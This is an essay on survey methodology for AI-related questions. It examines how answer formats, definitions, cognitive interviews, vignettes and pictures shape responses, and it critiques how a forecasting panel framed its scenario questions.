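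A third reply is that if the lower numbers were people's considered view, those who had thought more about the subject should give lower estimates. Yet researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. This is some evidence for the reply, but people may think more about the subject because they are already worried, and reading about AI gives little practice in telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million.

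Grace says that to her knowledge the effect had been seen only once, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. The 2015 experiments make some format effect less surprising than she suggests, but they don't report one close to a factor of 750,000.

### Which numbers to trust

The institute had not tried the odds format on experts or superforecasters by September 2024, when Karger's interview came out. In November 2025 one of its researchers replied to the online critique *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* that the institute was building tests of framing into that panel and would share the results later. Since then, no one seems to have published a replication of the 2022 comparison that surveys AI experts. Some experts do give tiny numbers. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger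 titotal, shows AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years, which range from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

The 1 in 15 million is hard to take literally. At a constant rate, it implies that humanity could expect to survive for more than a billion years. Mammal species typically last about one million years, which by itself would imply a risk of about 1 in 13,000 by 2100. Humans are more numerous and widespread than most mammals, but the survey answer would make them over a thousand times safer, even before counting any dangers they have created themselves. The 5% could still be far too high. The 1 in 30 million for AI can't be checked in the same way, because there is no record of earlier cases to compare it with.

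For risks well above 1%, percentages are probably better, because people can express them easily and "1-in-X" works badly for large probabilities. For risks below 1%, neither format has proved very reliable. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for these risks, but warns that readers can take 1 in 700 for a greater risk than 1 in 500 because the number is larger. Respondents filling in X could likewise enter a larger number to express a greater risk. Karger mentions early results from an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov in which some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others. Because the experiment had only a few hundred participants so far, Karger would not yet say what works.

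A comment on the institute's plans in *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests asking first for an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a figure within it. Respondents would not need to know anything about lightning deaths, but they could still just pick the lowest range. The next ESPAI could test how much these choices affect researchers' answers by randomly assigning them to percentages or odds, each with and without examples. With as many respondents as in 2023, each of the four groups would have nearly 700 people, easily enough to detect a tenfold difference, let alone a 750,000-fold one.

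## Definitions, interviews and written scenarios as remedies

When respondents misread a question, a better answer format does not help, but survey designers can add a definition, test the draft in interviews, or replace an abstract term with a written scenario. A definition adds only a line or two to the questionnaire. Interviews take days of work before the survey starts, and long scenarios use up respondents' time and patience.

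### Definitions on the page

The AIMS survey relies heavily on definitions. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes three rounds of the survey, with a total of 3,500 American adults in 2021 and 2023. Respondents saw a few definitions at the start, and each appeared again at the top of every page that used the term. The survey defined sentience, for example, as "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering".

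Without a shared definition, one respondent might take "sentient" to mean self-aware and another to mean very clever. Repeating the definition saves respondents from having to remember it, and keeping it the same makes the 2021 and 2023 results easier to compare, even though ChatGPT appeared in between. The survey team kept its definitions few and short to limit how much respondents had to read and how much its wording influenced them. It left terms such as "AI video game characters" undefined, and it regards people's own interpretations as part of the public opinion it wants to measure.

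Respondents can skip a definition, however often it appears. The AIMS team removed people who failed an attention check, but passing it doesn't prove that they read the definitions. Some evidence suggests that respondents noticed the word "sentient". In 2023, 61% of one sample agreed that torturing robots or AIs is wrong, and about 76% of another agreed when the statement said "sentient" robots or AIs. But people who skipped the definition and already knew roughly what "sentient" means would have answered the same way.

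A definition can also influence opinions. The one for sentience mentions suffering, which is a reason to object to torture, so it may account for part of that 15-point gap. Anthis and colleagues found that people attributed less of a mind to large language models than to AI in general. On a scale from 0 to 100, average ratings for analytical thinking were 58 for language models and 67 for AI in general, and for having feelings they were 32 and 37. The survey had defined robots and AIs as "intelligent entities built by humans" and language models as "algorithms". In the experiment by Langer and colleagues, people rated "artificial intelligence" as more capable than "an algorithm" when neither term was defined, so some of the difference between the AIMS ratings could come from the definitions.

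More precise definitions leave less room for misreading, but they are harder to take in. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote to the same article describes AGI as beating "the top human performance" on most such tasks, which is a higher standard. Since the institute's own footnote changes the definition, respondents in a hurry probably simplify it too.

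### Cognitive interviews and follow-up probes

Researchers use cognitive interviews to test a draft questionnaire before the survey goes out. An interviewer asks one person at a time to think aloud while answering, or pauses to ask follow-up questions, called probes. Useful probes for a question about AI risk include "What did you take 'human control' to mean?", "How did you arrive at 5%?" and "Can you repeat the question in your own words?" The researchers then revise the draft and try it on new people.

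A few interviews are enough to find common misreadings. If a share *m* of the population misreads a question, the chance that at least one of *n* interviewees will do so is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

Ten interviews have an 89% chance of revealing a misreading that affects a fifth of the population, but only a 40% chance of revealing one that affects a twentieth. Thirty interviews would raise the second figure to 79%. These figures assume that the interviewees resemble the population and that the interviewer notices the misreading. Thinking aloud may also make people read more carefully than they would alone at a screen, in which case interviews will miss errors caused by haste.

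The ESPAI team developed the questions for its first survey, in 2016, through interviews with machine-learning researchers, and the later surveys are very similar. Grace and colleagues also randomly assigned respondents to different versions of some questions. Comparing the answers measures the size of a wording effect, while interviews can suggest its cause. For example, listening to 20 researchers as they answer the questions about tasks and occupations would be an inexpensive way to look for the cause of the 69-year gap between the two forecasts.

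Interviews with so few people cannot show how common a misreading is. Researchers can find that out by putting a probe in the survey itself, as Second Raven did when it asked people what they had pictured. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly asks panellists to explain their forecasts in writing in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that it launched in June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations. They dropped one question, about the share of lesson time in which American pupils would use AI tools, because of "substantial misinterpretation", which the written explanations presumably helped to reveal. But people who explain why they expect fast progress don't necessarily say what they think their number stands for, and this caused a problem with another question on the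 panel (see below).

### Fixing the case and varying its parts

A definition sets the boundaries of a term, while a written vignette describes one case within them. For example, a survey can describe an AI system that runs a city's power grid, state what it may do without permission, and ask whether people trust that system rather than "advanced AI" in general. All respondents then judge the same system, as long as they read the description and don't imagine many extra details.

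Researchers can also vary parts of the description at random to learn which ones affect people's answers. *Mapping acceptance* (Brauner, 2024) gives the example of a job application that stays the same except for the applicant's age, ethnicity or social group. The power-grid description could vary in whether operators can switch the system off, whether a company or the government runs it, and whether it has ever caused a blackout, which makes eight versions. With 800 respondents, only 100 would read each version, but 400 would read about a system with an off switch and 400 about one without. Suppose 60% of the first group and 45% of the second supported using the system. Because the other two features would be balanced between the groups, the off switch would account for the 15-point difference, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The same 800 responses would give equally precise estimates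 for the other two features.

This design measures differences between versions better than it measures overall support. If every version mentions a hospital that depends on the grid, that detail may lower support in all of them, and the experiment won't reveal this because nobody reads a version without it.

### Vivid and plain stories

A scenario can affect people's feelings as well as what they picture. In a 2023 experiment led by Tabi Ward, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia, recruited through Prolific, reported their concern about AI risks before and after reading a short story about a danger from AI, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. *If trying to communicate about AI risks,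 make it vivid* reports that concern rose after every story, and rose more after the versions about an individual.

The difference between the versions was statistically significant (*p* = 0.016) but small, at 0.06 points on the measure of concern. That is equivalent to six readers in a hundred moving up by one point while the rest did not change. Pollsters choosing between a named victim and a statistic can therefore expect the choice to matter little, at least for stories like these. The rise in concern after reading either version is harder to interpret, because people who have just read about a danger can guess what the researchers hope to find.

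Ward's team attributes the difference between the versions to vividness. Participants rated the stories about individuals as more vivid (one caption says the opposite, which must be a mistake), and after adjusting for vividness and how controllable the risk seemed, the difference fell from 0.06 to 0.02 and was no longer significant. The team's conclusion that vividness fully explains the effect is too strong, because the margin of error on the remaining 0.02 is about 0.06, so most or all of the original difference could still be there. The team also randomized which story people read but not how vivid they found it, so some may have found a story vivid because it worried them.

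### Many short cases

Long scenarios leave room for only a few cases per survey. In Brauner's micro-scenario method, each respondent answers the same few questions, usually three to five, about many short cases, such as how risky and how useful a technology seems. A case can be a sentence or two, an image or a single word. The measurements are less reliable than they would be with several questions about the same thing, but the method can compare dozens of technologies in one survey.

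Researchers can then average the answers in two ways. Averaging one person's ratings across all cases shows how that person tends to see technology, which can be compared with their age or personality. Averaging everyone's ratings of one case shows how the public sees that technology, and researchers can plot these averages by risk and usefulness. The two kinds of average can show different patterns. If people rate AI weapons as riskier and less useful than AI translation, risk and usefulness are negatively related across those cases. But people who see more risk in translation than others do won't necessarily find it less useful.

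AIMS included a list of this kind, though it did not use the term "micro-scenarios". Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much moral concern they should show for 11 kinds of robots and AIs. Exact digital copies of human brains averaged 3.43, human-like companion robots 3.34, AI personal assistants 3.02, complex language algorithms 2.90 and AI video game characters 2.46. A single question about concern for "AIs" would not have shown this spread of almost a full point.

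Shorter scenarios leave more room for misreading. Brauner acknowledges that responses to a single word mainly measure the feelings people associate with it. People asked about "complex language algorithms" have to decide for themselves whether the term means ChatGPT or a spellchecker, so a lower rating may reflect either the technology or its name.

### Shared cases and rating scales

People can understand a question the same way and still use its scale differently. Someone who dislikes extremes may choose 6 out of 10 for a worry that another person would rate 9. In 2004, Gary King, Christopher Murray and colleagues proposed a correction called anchoring vignettes. Respondents rate themselves and a few imaginary people, whose descriptions are the same for everyone. The researcher then records where respondents place themselves relative to these people.

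Suppose a survey describes Dana, who sometimes wonders about AI but never discusses it, and Lee, who loses sleep over AI and has written to a politician about it. Two respondents, Anna and Ben, each rate Dana's, Lee's and their own concern about AI from 1 to 10.

| Rating | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's concern | 5 | 2 |
| Lee's concern | 9 | 4 |
| Own concern | 7 | 5 |
| Position | Between Dana and Lee | Above Lee |

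Anna rates her worry at 7 and Ben rates his at 5, but Ben ranks as more concerned when they compare themselves with two imaginary people, Dana and Lee. The comparison has five possible positions, from below Dana to above Lee. Anna is in the third, between Dana and Lee, and Ben is in the fifth, above Lee.

The correction assumes that Anna and Ben understand the descriptions of Dana and Lee in the same way, and that each applies the same standard to themselves as to the imaginary people. The second assumption would fail if Ben judged others more harshly than himself.

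King and his colleagues developed the method to compare countries. Chinese respondents rated their say in government higher than Mexican respondents rated theirs, although Mexico had competitive national elections and China did not. Correcting for how each group rated the shared cases reversed the order. A survey like the Ipsos AI Monitor, which compares nervousness about AI in 30 countries, could use the same approach, though this is an inference from research on politics and health. The method would not correct for different readings of "AI", such as Anna worrying about chatbots and Ben about robot soldiers.

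### Three futures for 2030

The first LEAP survey, in summer 2025, shows how a detailed scenario question can go wrong. It described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, each with claims about many different abilities. The table gives four of them.

| Ability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI handles about half of those that take an expert 8 hours | AI handles almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
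| Fiction | Respectable short stories, but novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that publishers could release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer or Booker Prize |
| Driverless cars | None can drive everywhere a person can | Robotaxis can drive everywhere a person can | They are also 99.9% safer than human drivers |
| Household robots | Slowly load a dishwasher in some homes, with occasional help | Do so in any American home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |

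AI in 2030 could match the rapid scenario on software and the slow one on household robots. The instructions covered such mixed outcomes, and people were supposed to choose the scenario that matched best overall, but each person had to decide how much weight to give different abilities, such as doing the dishes and writing a novel.

Readers may also fill in the gaps in a description differently. Yarrow Bouchard points out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* that some people might take the listed abilities to be all that AI can do, while others might see them as examples of thousands more. In that case, a long description doesn't give everyone the same idea of the AI they're being asked about.

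### From a share of people to a probability

Murphy and colleagues asked panellists what percentage of the panel, at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario as the best match. The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, leaving 49% for moderate. But the first version of the report, released on 10 November 2025, said the average expert saw a "23% chance" of the world most closely matching the rapid scenario.

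Bouchard objected that a share of people is not a probability, and gave the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain volcano has erupted. Almost all of them will agree on whether it has, so someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely might answer 100%, and someone who thinks it is 49% likely might answer 0%.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that the institute had mixed up: how likely rapid progress is, how likely it is that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and what share of the panel will choose it. The panel had answered the third, a footnote described the second, and the main text reported the result as if it answered the first.

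The difference can be large. Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of panellists will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 20% will choose it otherwise. If the expert sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, the share they should expect is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

According to titotal, the institute scores answers by their squared error, and 36% is the best answer under that rule. With absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share the expert expects in the more likely case. An expert with these views of the panel who answered 23% would think rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. If they expected 10% of panellists to choose "rapid" mistakenly, instead of 20%, the chance would be about 16%. The 90%, 20% and 10% are invented, but nobody can convert the published 23% into a probability without knowing what panellists thought of one another's judgement.

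It is also unlikely that many panellists did this calculation. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly scenario descriptions, with no reminder at the end of what the number should represent. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it as asking for the chance that a scenario would be the most popular choice. A single interview with the probe "What does your number stand for?" might have revealed the problem before the survey.

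The institute asked for predictions of the panel's view because nobody can check objectively whether progress was "rapid", but the institute can survey the panel in December 2030 and reward accurate predictions of the result. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, added that asking about the group keeps a stubborn panellist's own view separate from what other experts will say. titotal replied that one number cannot separate them. Someone might answer 50% because they are unsure about AI, or because they expect the panel to choose at random. titotal suggested asking people directly for their own probability and adding a second question that the institute can score.

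By 2 December the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the point had no large effect on the report's results, since several pieces of evidence supported each of its five main findings. This is a fair defence of the report as a whole, as titotal acknowledges, but the correction can't show how people who misread the question would have answered if they had understood it.

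*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a later survey that asked for probabilities of the same scenarios. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance, leaving 38.6% for slow progress, and gave rapid progress alone about 14%. Compared with the LEAP averages, slow was about 11 points higher and rapid 9 points lower. If LEAP respondents expected some panellists to choose at random, this would pull every predicted share toward a third. That could explain why rapid was higher in LEAP, but not why slow was below a third there. The two surveys also had different respondents and dates, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the question.

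The panel's AGI question from spring 2026 is clearer because it asked experts for the probability that more than half of panellists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, but the heading above this result omits the condition and gives 2050 as the forecast. For someone who gave both median answers, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and it would not reach 50% until around 2057.

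### Whether the mildest scenario was mild

Bouchard originally objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, so respondents who expected little had no suitable option. Bouchard cited Metaculus forecasters, who did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032, and a Morgan Stanley analyst, who expected one around 2035. Bouchard put the chance of AI having the slow scenario's abilities by the end of 2030 at well below 0.1%.

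One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario describes, and that some people thought AI had already reached that scenario. The disagreement depends partly on whether every claim in a scenario has to come true. Ten independent claims that are each 90% likely have a 35% chance of all being true, so a list of fairly safe predictions can be unlikely as a whole and still be the best match. Murphy and colleagues added to the confusion by summarising the slow scenario as a plateau at "close-to-current levels", although it includes robots loading dishwashers in people's homes.

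Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued against Bouchard that most respondents apparently did not consider the slow scenario hard to reach, since they gave it only 28%. Bouchard answered that a high percentage could equally have been taken as proof that the wording did no harm, and that only a second version of the question could settle the matter. Bouchard is right that a second version is needed, because people who take the middle option as a hint about what is normal would also produce something like 28%, 49% and 23%. The institute could give a random half of the panel a fourth scenario in which AI in 2030 is about as capable as in 2025. If the two mildest scenarios together then got far more than 28%, the original range had pushed people toward faster progress.

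The author who replied to Bouchard said that the team had tried versions with a section on current abilities, but that longer questions also make answers worse. Bouchard's 0.1% now looks far too low for the software claims. In May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the evaluation organisation METR found that an Anthropic model could complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability. The slow scenario requires success on only half of eight-hour jobs, so AI was probably close to that standard or past it within a year of the survey. METR's finding does not cover the robots, however, and the question included no rule for weighing the robot claims against the software claims.

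## What pictures do to survey answers in general

People who read the same scenario may imagine it differently, and showing them a picture is one way to prevent this. Survey designers have used photographs as decoration, as illustrations of single questions and as replacements for written scenarios. Most experiments on these uses concern everyday subjects such as shopping, health, crime and elections, so applying their results to surveys about AI is an inference.

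### What to expect from a picture

A picture shows everyone the same thing, takes less reading than a paragraph and may hold people's attention. The psychologist Allan Paivio's dual coding theory, in which the mind has one system for words and another for images, gives a reason to expect some of this. In *Fear of the Dark?*, Eifler and Petzold (2022) apply the theory to surveys. In their account, people process a written scenario first as words and then as a mental image built from those words, which may differ from reader to reader. A photograph engages both systems at once and gives everyone the same starting image.

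Pictures can also distort survey answers, partly because they have to show details that a sentence can leave out. The sentence "a robot helps an elderly man out of bed" doesn't specify how tall the robot is, whether it has a face or whether the man looks frightened, but an illustrator has to decide all of this. Respondents may react to those details, or to the emotion in the scene, rather than to the idea. They may also judge all care robots by the one in the drawing.

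A split-ballot experiment can test each of these claims. They concern three separate outcomes: whether people respond and finish, whether they understand the question as intended, and what attitude they report.

| Claim about pictures | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| They narrow the referent | People give more similar accounts of what they pictured | Comprehension |
| They need less reading | Answers come faster, with fewer "don't know" answers, above all from weak readers | Response and comprehension |
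| They hold attention | More people finish the survey | Response |
| They add unintended details | Two pictures of the same thing produce different answers | Attitude |
| They stir emotion | The average shifts, but people understand the question no better | Attitude |
| One example stands for a class | Answers about the class move towards answers about the example | Attitude |

A shift in the average answer is not enough to show that a picture did harm. If a picture of someone using a chatbot had made everyone in Second Raven's survey think about individuals rather than society, agreement could have risen from 51% to 62% just because everyone was answering about the same thing. That would be an improvement only if the author meant to ask about individuals.

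The spread of the answers would hardly reveal the change. The variance of a yes/no answer is *p*(1 − *p*), here about 0.250, and it splits into the variance within Second Raven's two groups, where agreement was 62% and 31%, and the variance between them:

0.250 = 0.228 + 0.022

Differences in what respondents imagined account for only about 9% of the spread in answers, even though they could move the average by 11 points in one direction or 20 in the other. A researcher who wants to know whether a picture narrowed the range of things respondents imagined has to ask them what they imagined.

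### Whether pictures keep people answering

In 2015, students at the University of Bonn received an online survey about stress and how they spent their time. In *Effects of Header Images on Different Devices in Web Surveys*, Trübner (2020) randomly varied whether the top of every page showed a photograph of a lecture, a photograph of students on the campus lawn or no picture.

| | No picture | Either picture |
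|---|---|---|
| Left on the first page | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| Completed the survey | 81.8% | 84.5% |
| Skipped at least one question | 19.5% | 16.8% |
| Wrote a comment at the end | 14.3% | 16.6% |

All four differences favour the pictures, but only the first is statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), and four independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 15% of the time by chance. The difference in skipped questions, which comes closest to the prediction about "don't know" answers, has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the pictures may have reduced skipping substantially or not at all.

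Barth (2014), in *Does the Choice of Header Images influence Responses?*, describes an earlier and larger survey at the same university. Three versions had a photograph of expensive, average or shabby student housing at the top of every page, and a fourth had no photograph. Among the 6,074 students who opened the survey, the share who took part properly did not differ significantly between the four versions. Couper, Tourangeau and Kenyon (2004), in *Picture This! Exploring Visual Effects in Web Surveys*, found that pictures did not make surveys more enjoyable in an American experiment with 2,385 participants. Trübner suggests that people now expect pictures online and no longer regard them as a bonus.

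There is no sign that decorative pictures keep many more people in a survey, but pictures that replace text have a better chance of saving effort. In *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave people from different cultural groups either written or pictorial versions of imaginary patients, who served as shared cases like Dana and Lee in the previous section. The pictures greatly reduced the time people needed. But *Worth 1000 Words?*, an experiment on choosing between election candidates, found that people had more difficulty with images than with a table of the same facts. This is probably because a table puts each fact in a fixed place, while viewers of an image have to search for it.

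### When a picture changes what people count

Photographs can affect how people interpret a vague term. Couper, Tourangeau and Kenyon asked people how often they did certain activities, and showed some of them a photograph of a frequent example and others a photograph of a rare one. When the question was about shopping trips in the past month, one photograph showed grocery shopping and the other showed clothes shopping. According to Trübner's summary, people reported more events with the frequent example and fewer with the rare one on four of the six topics. Survey researchers call this an assimilation effect, because the answers move towards the content of the picture.

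For example, a person might buy groceries eight times a month and clothes twice. If they count only what is pictured, they will answer eight after seeing the grocery photograph, two after seeing the clothes photograph, and ten after seeing both. In the experiment, people who saw both pictures answered much like those who saw only the frequent example. This is consistent with people counting only what was pictured, since the frequent purchase makes up most of the total.

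The pictures therefore narrowed what people took the question to be about, as supporters of pictures predict, but often to something the question writer did not intend. If the writer meant every kind of shopping, the clothes photograph made the answers worse. The grocery photograph may have made them better by reminding people of routine trips they would have left out, but only a record of actual trips could show whether it did.

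A picture can also affect answers to later questions. People who had seen a photograph of fast food said they had enjoyed their last meal less, and spent less on it, than people who had seen a photograph of an expensive restaurant. Since people were assigned to the groups at random, the photograph must have changed which meal they recalled or how they judged it.

Written instructions can counteract the effects of pictures. Toepoel and Couper (2011), in *Can Verbal Instructions Counteract Visual Context Effects in Web Surveys?*, varied both the picture and a written instruction about what to count. The archive entry for their data, *Leisure time expenditure*, describes nine versions, which combined three kinds of picture with three kinds of instruction. In a second round, people kept their instruction but received a new randomly chosen picture. Both pictures and instructions changed the answers,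 but instructions had the stronger effect. People paid more attention to the instruction when it contradicted the picture. There was little evidence that they rated the versions with pictures any better.

If a sentence such as "include trips for groceries, clothes and anything else" can clarify a vague term, it does so more reliably than a photograph and doesn't leave out a category by accident. The case for using a picture is stronger when such a sentence is hard to write or people won't read it.

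A picture can also make people misread a question. *How visual surveys influence respondent engagement*, by the market research company Kantar, describes a test in which people saw the question "drink smoothies?" with or without a drawing of a blender full of fruit. Twice as many people interpreted the question better without the drawing. Many who saw the drawing apparently thought the question was about making smoothies at home, although they bought theirs in shops. Kantar gives no sample size, so the factor of two means little, but the mistake is easy to understand.

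### When a picture becomes a standard of comparison

In *Visual Context Effects in Web Surveys*, Couper, Conrad and Tourangeau (2007) asked people to rate their own health. Some saw a photograph of a woman exercising, and others saw one of a sick woman in a hospital bed. In three surveys, people consistently rated their health lower if they had seen the fit woman. Their answers moved away from the picture, which is called a contrast effect and is the opposite of assimilation.

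Barth explains the two directions by how people use the picture. They take it as a suggestion of what to include when they have to decide what a term covers, but compare themselves with the person in it when they have to rate themselves on a scale with no fixed standard. Seeing a runner does not make people less healthy or change how easy the question about health is to understand, so the result is a clear case of a shift in the reported attitude with no gain in comprehension.

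Barth expected the photographs of housing to have the same effect, making students who saw shabby tower blocks more satisfied with their own rooms and those who saw an elegant apartment less satisfied. On a scale from 1 to 5, average satisfaction was 3.63 among students who saw the shabby housing, 3.52 among those who saw the average housing, 3.54 among those who saw the expensive housing and 3.55 among those who saw no photograph. The differences were not significant. The gap between the shabby and expensive versions was 0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.10, so the result rules out a large contrast effect but not a small one. Ratings of Bonn as beautiful and as cheap differed by no more than 0.02 between any two versions.

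Barth suggests that people treat a picture as decoration if it stays at the top of every page. Barth's respondents had certainly noticed the pictures, because several complained in the comments that the photographs were absurdly bleak or glamorous. But repetition alone can't explain the result, since Trübner also repeated the pictures and did find effects. In Trübner's study, students using a computer reported about 13.6 hours a week in class without a picture, and 2.1 hours more with either photograph on the left of the page. The share who said they spent too much time in class was about 11% without a picture and about 17% with the lecture photograph on the left.

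Trübner calls these effects negligibly small, although two hours is about 15% of the students' time in class. A more serious problem is that the effects may not be real. The photograph of students relaxing on a lawn added exactly as many hours as the photograph of a lecture, so what the pictures showed seems to have made no difference. Trübner also advises putting pictures on the right, because only those on the left had significant effects. But pictures on the right added about 1.5 hours, and the difference of roughly half an hour is well within the margin of error.

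Many people also never look at the pictures. *Respondent Processing of Images in Web Surveys* reports two studies that tracked people's eyes as they answered. Fewer than half looked at the images. Those who looked for at least 60 milliseconds gave answers that the images had influenced, and the others showed no effect. If a share *s* of respondents look and the picture shifts their answers by *e* on average, the published effect is

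*s* × *e*

When *s* is below one half, the effect on the people who look is more than twice the published effect. For Trübner's students, this would mean that those who looked at the photograph reported over four more hours of class per week because of it. That is hard to believe, which is another reason to suspect that chance inflated the estimate. The formula also means that an experiment can find almost no effect because people ignored the picture, even if a more prominent picture could have a large one.

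### Photographs in place of written scenarios

Eifler and Petzold compared written and photographic scenarios in a survey completed by 1,149 students at the University of Halle. Each student judged how unsafe they would feel in eight urban scenes, drawn from a set of 48 that varied five features: a wide square or an underpass, litter, teenagers drinking or a couple out for a walk, the presence of other adults, and lighting or video surveillance. A randomly chosen part of the sample read descriptions such as "The place is brightly lit", and the rest saw photographs that 15 trained students had checked against the text.

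All five features affected fear in both formats, in the direction criminologists had predicted. Effects differed between formats only for physical features such as darkness, which affected fear somewhat more in photographs. The written scenarios had slightly less measurement error, which counts against the prediction from dual coding theory. If photographs give everyone the same mental image, answers to them should vary less for unexplained reasons.

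Eifler and Petzold see the stronger effect of darkness as a modest point in favour of photographs. They may be right, because "only dimly lit" can mean different things to different readers, while a photograph shows how dark the place is. But the stronger reaction is not necessarily more accurate, since a dark photograph might be more frightening than the real street. The survey did not measure how people feel on the street itself.

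An earlier study by Eifler observed how often people break minor rules and compared this with answers to written and visual scenarios. Answers to the written versions overstated how often people cross at a red light and understated how often they cycle through one. Both formats overstated how often people would ignore a lost letter, but the visual one did so by less. This is some evidence that pictures can bring answers closer to reality, though only for one kind of behaviour. Eifler and Petzold also describe a study by Rashotte in which viewers of a video and readers of a description formed their impressions of the same event from different pieces of information. Gestures and other nonverbal behaviour were clearer on video.

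Hu and colleagues provide the best evidence that pictures can improve comprehension. Their cases described three levels of health, and people told the levels apart better in pictures than in text. With pictures, people also seemed more likely to judge themselves by the same standard as the imaginary patients. The correction for differences in how people use scales depends on that assumption. It also assumes that different groups understand the same case in the same way, but they may not, and the pictures did not solve that problem.

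In all these studies, pictures did best with things that people can see, such as darkness, gestures and visible signs of illness. Pictures also suit product design. *Verbal versus Realistic Pictorial Representations in Conjoint-Analysis with Design Attributes* (Vriens and colleagues, 1998) compared written descriptions of designs with realistic pictures, because software had made it easy to show people a design that nobody had built. A drawing can show the shape of a lamp better than a sentence can, but it is much less useful for conveying a price, a legal duty or whether a machine can refuse an order.

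### Readers who struggle with text

The surveys in Bonn and Halle tested pictures on students, who read easily and so need them least. If pictures help by reducing the amount of reading, the benefit should be largest for people with low literacy, who may skip a written scenario or answer questions about it without understanding it. Finding no benefit among students doesn't rule out a large one for this group. Pictures could also reduce unit and item non-response, since people who find a questionnaire hard to read are more likely to give up.

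Comics may have an advantage over single photographs because they can show events in order. A consent form for an operation, for example, has to explain what happens first, what can go wrong and what the patient can refuse. Consent forms are also good for testing comprehension because questions about them have right answers. A researcher could measure people's reading ability, randomly assign them the text, a comic or both, then ask which risks the form mentioned. If the comic raised weak readers' scores and left strong readers' scores unchanged, it would have helped weak readers by reducing how much they had to read. If it made people more willing to have the operation but didn't raise their scores, it would have persuaded them without improving their comprehension.

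However, readers of comics have to know the order of the panels, recognise the same character from one panel to the next and tell thoughts from speech. Adding a comic to the full text also saves no reading, unless people skip the text.

### One picture for a whole class

A picture of an election candidate can add a lot that nobody intended. In *Introducing the Visual Conjoint*, Vecchiato and Munger (2024) ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between invented options whose features vary at random. Their 500 American participants each chose one candidate from each of five pairs. The candidates appeared either as a table of facts or as a Twitter profile with a photograph, a short biography and two posts.

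A candidate's gender significantly affected people's choices only in the profiles, although the evidence that its effect differed between the two formats was weak (*p* < 0.10). Education mattered less in the profiles than in the table, as Vecchiato and Munger had predicted. They had also expected race to matter more when people could see it, but it mattered significantly less. After seeing the results, they suggested that the word "Black" in a table can call up a stereotype, while the photographs, which were professional portraits of real members of Congress, showed race together with a suit, a confident smile and other signs of success.

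*Worth 1000 Words?*, by contrast, found little difference between the results from images and from a table, and no systematic effect from unintended features of the photographs. The findings may differ because Vecchiato and Munger, besides changing the medium, moved education and profession from their own boxes in the table to a small line of biography. That would make these details less noticeable even without a photograph. Their estimates are also less precise than planned, because they expected 10,000 observations for each format, but 500 people each choosing within five pairs of candidates provide only 5,000.

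Vecchiato and Munger argue that the right format depends on the situation the researcher wants to learn about, not that their profiles are better than a table. Many voters do come across politicians on social media, so the argument is sound for candidates, but it is less helpful for things that people have never encountered in any form.

Researchers can limit unintended details by checking the pictures first. Pessin and Munger (2026), in *Beyond Text*, used AI to generate images of homes and their occupants for a study of who gets the blame for housework. They had three AI models rate the images on qualities such as how professional and attractive the people looked, and made new versions until images of the same type had similar ratings. This reduces the differences that the researchers thought of, at least by the models' ratings, but respondents may still react to a detail that nobody rated.

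Using several pictures of each thing is a more general safeguard. Suppose that every picture has a quirk that shifts answers up or down, with a standard deviation of *τ* across all the pictures a designer could have chosen. If an experiment compares two things and uses *k* pictures of each, the quirks alone give the difference a standard deviation of

√(2*τ*²/*k*)

With *τ* at 4 percentage points, this is 5.7 points for one picture of each kind and 1.8 points for ten of each. The number of respondents is not in the formula, so a larger sample doesn't reduce it. The experiment on self-rated health found the same effect in three surveys, but if all three used the same two photographs, something peculiar to those two women could have contributed each time. Photographs of ten fit women and ten sick women would have given a better estimate of the effect of showing a fit or a sick person.

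## Illustrated scenarios in surveys about AI

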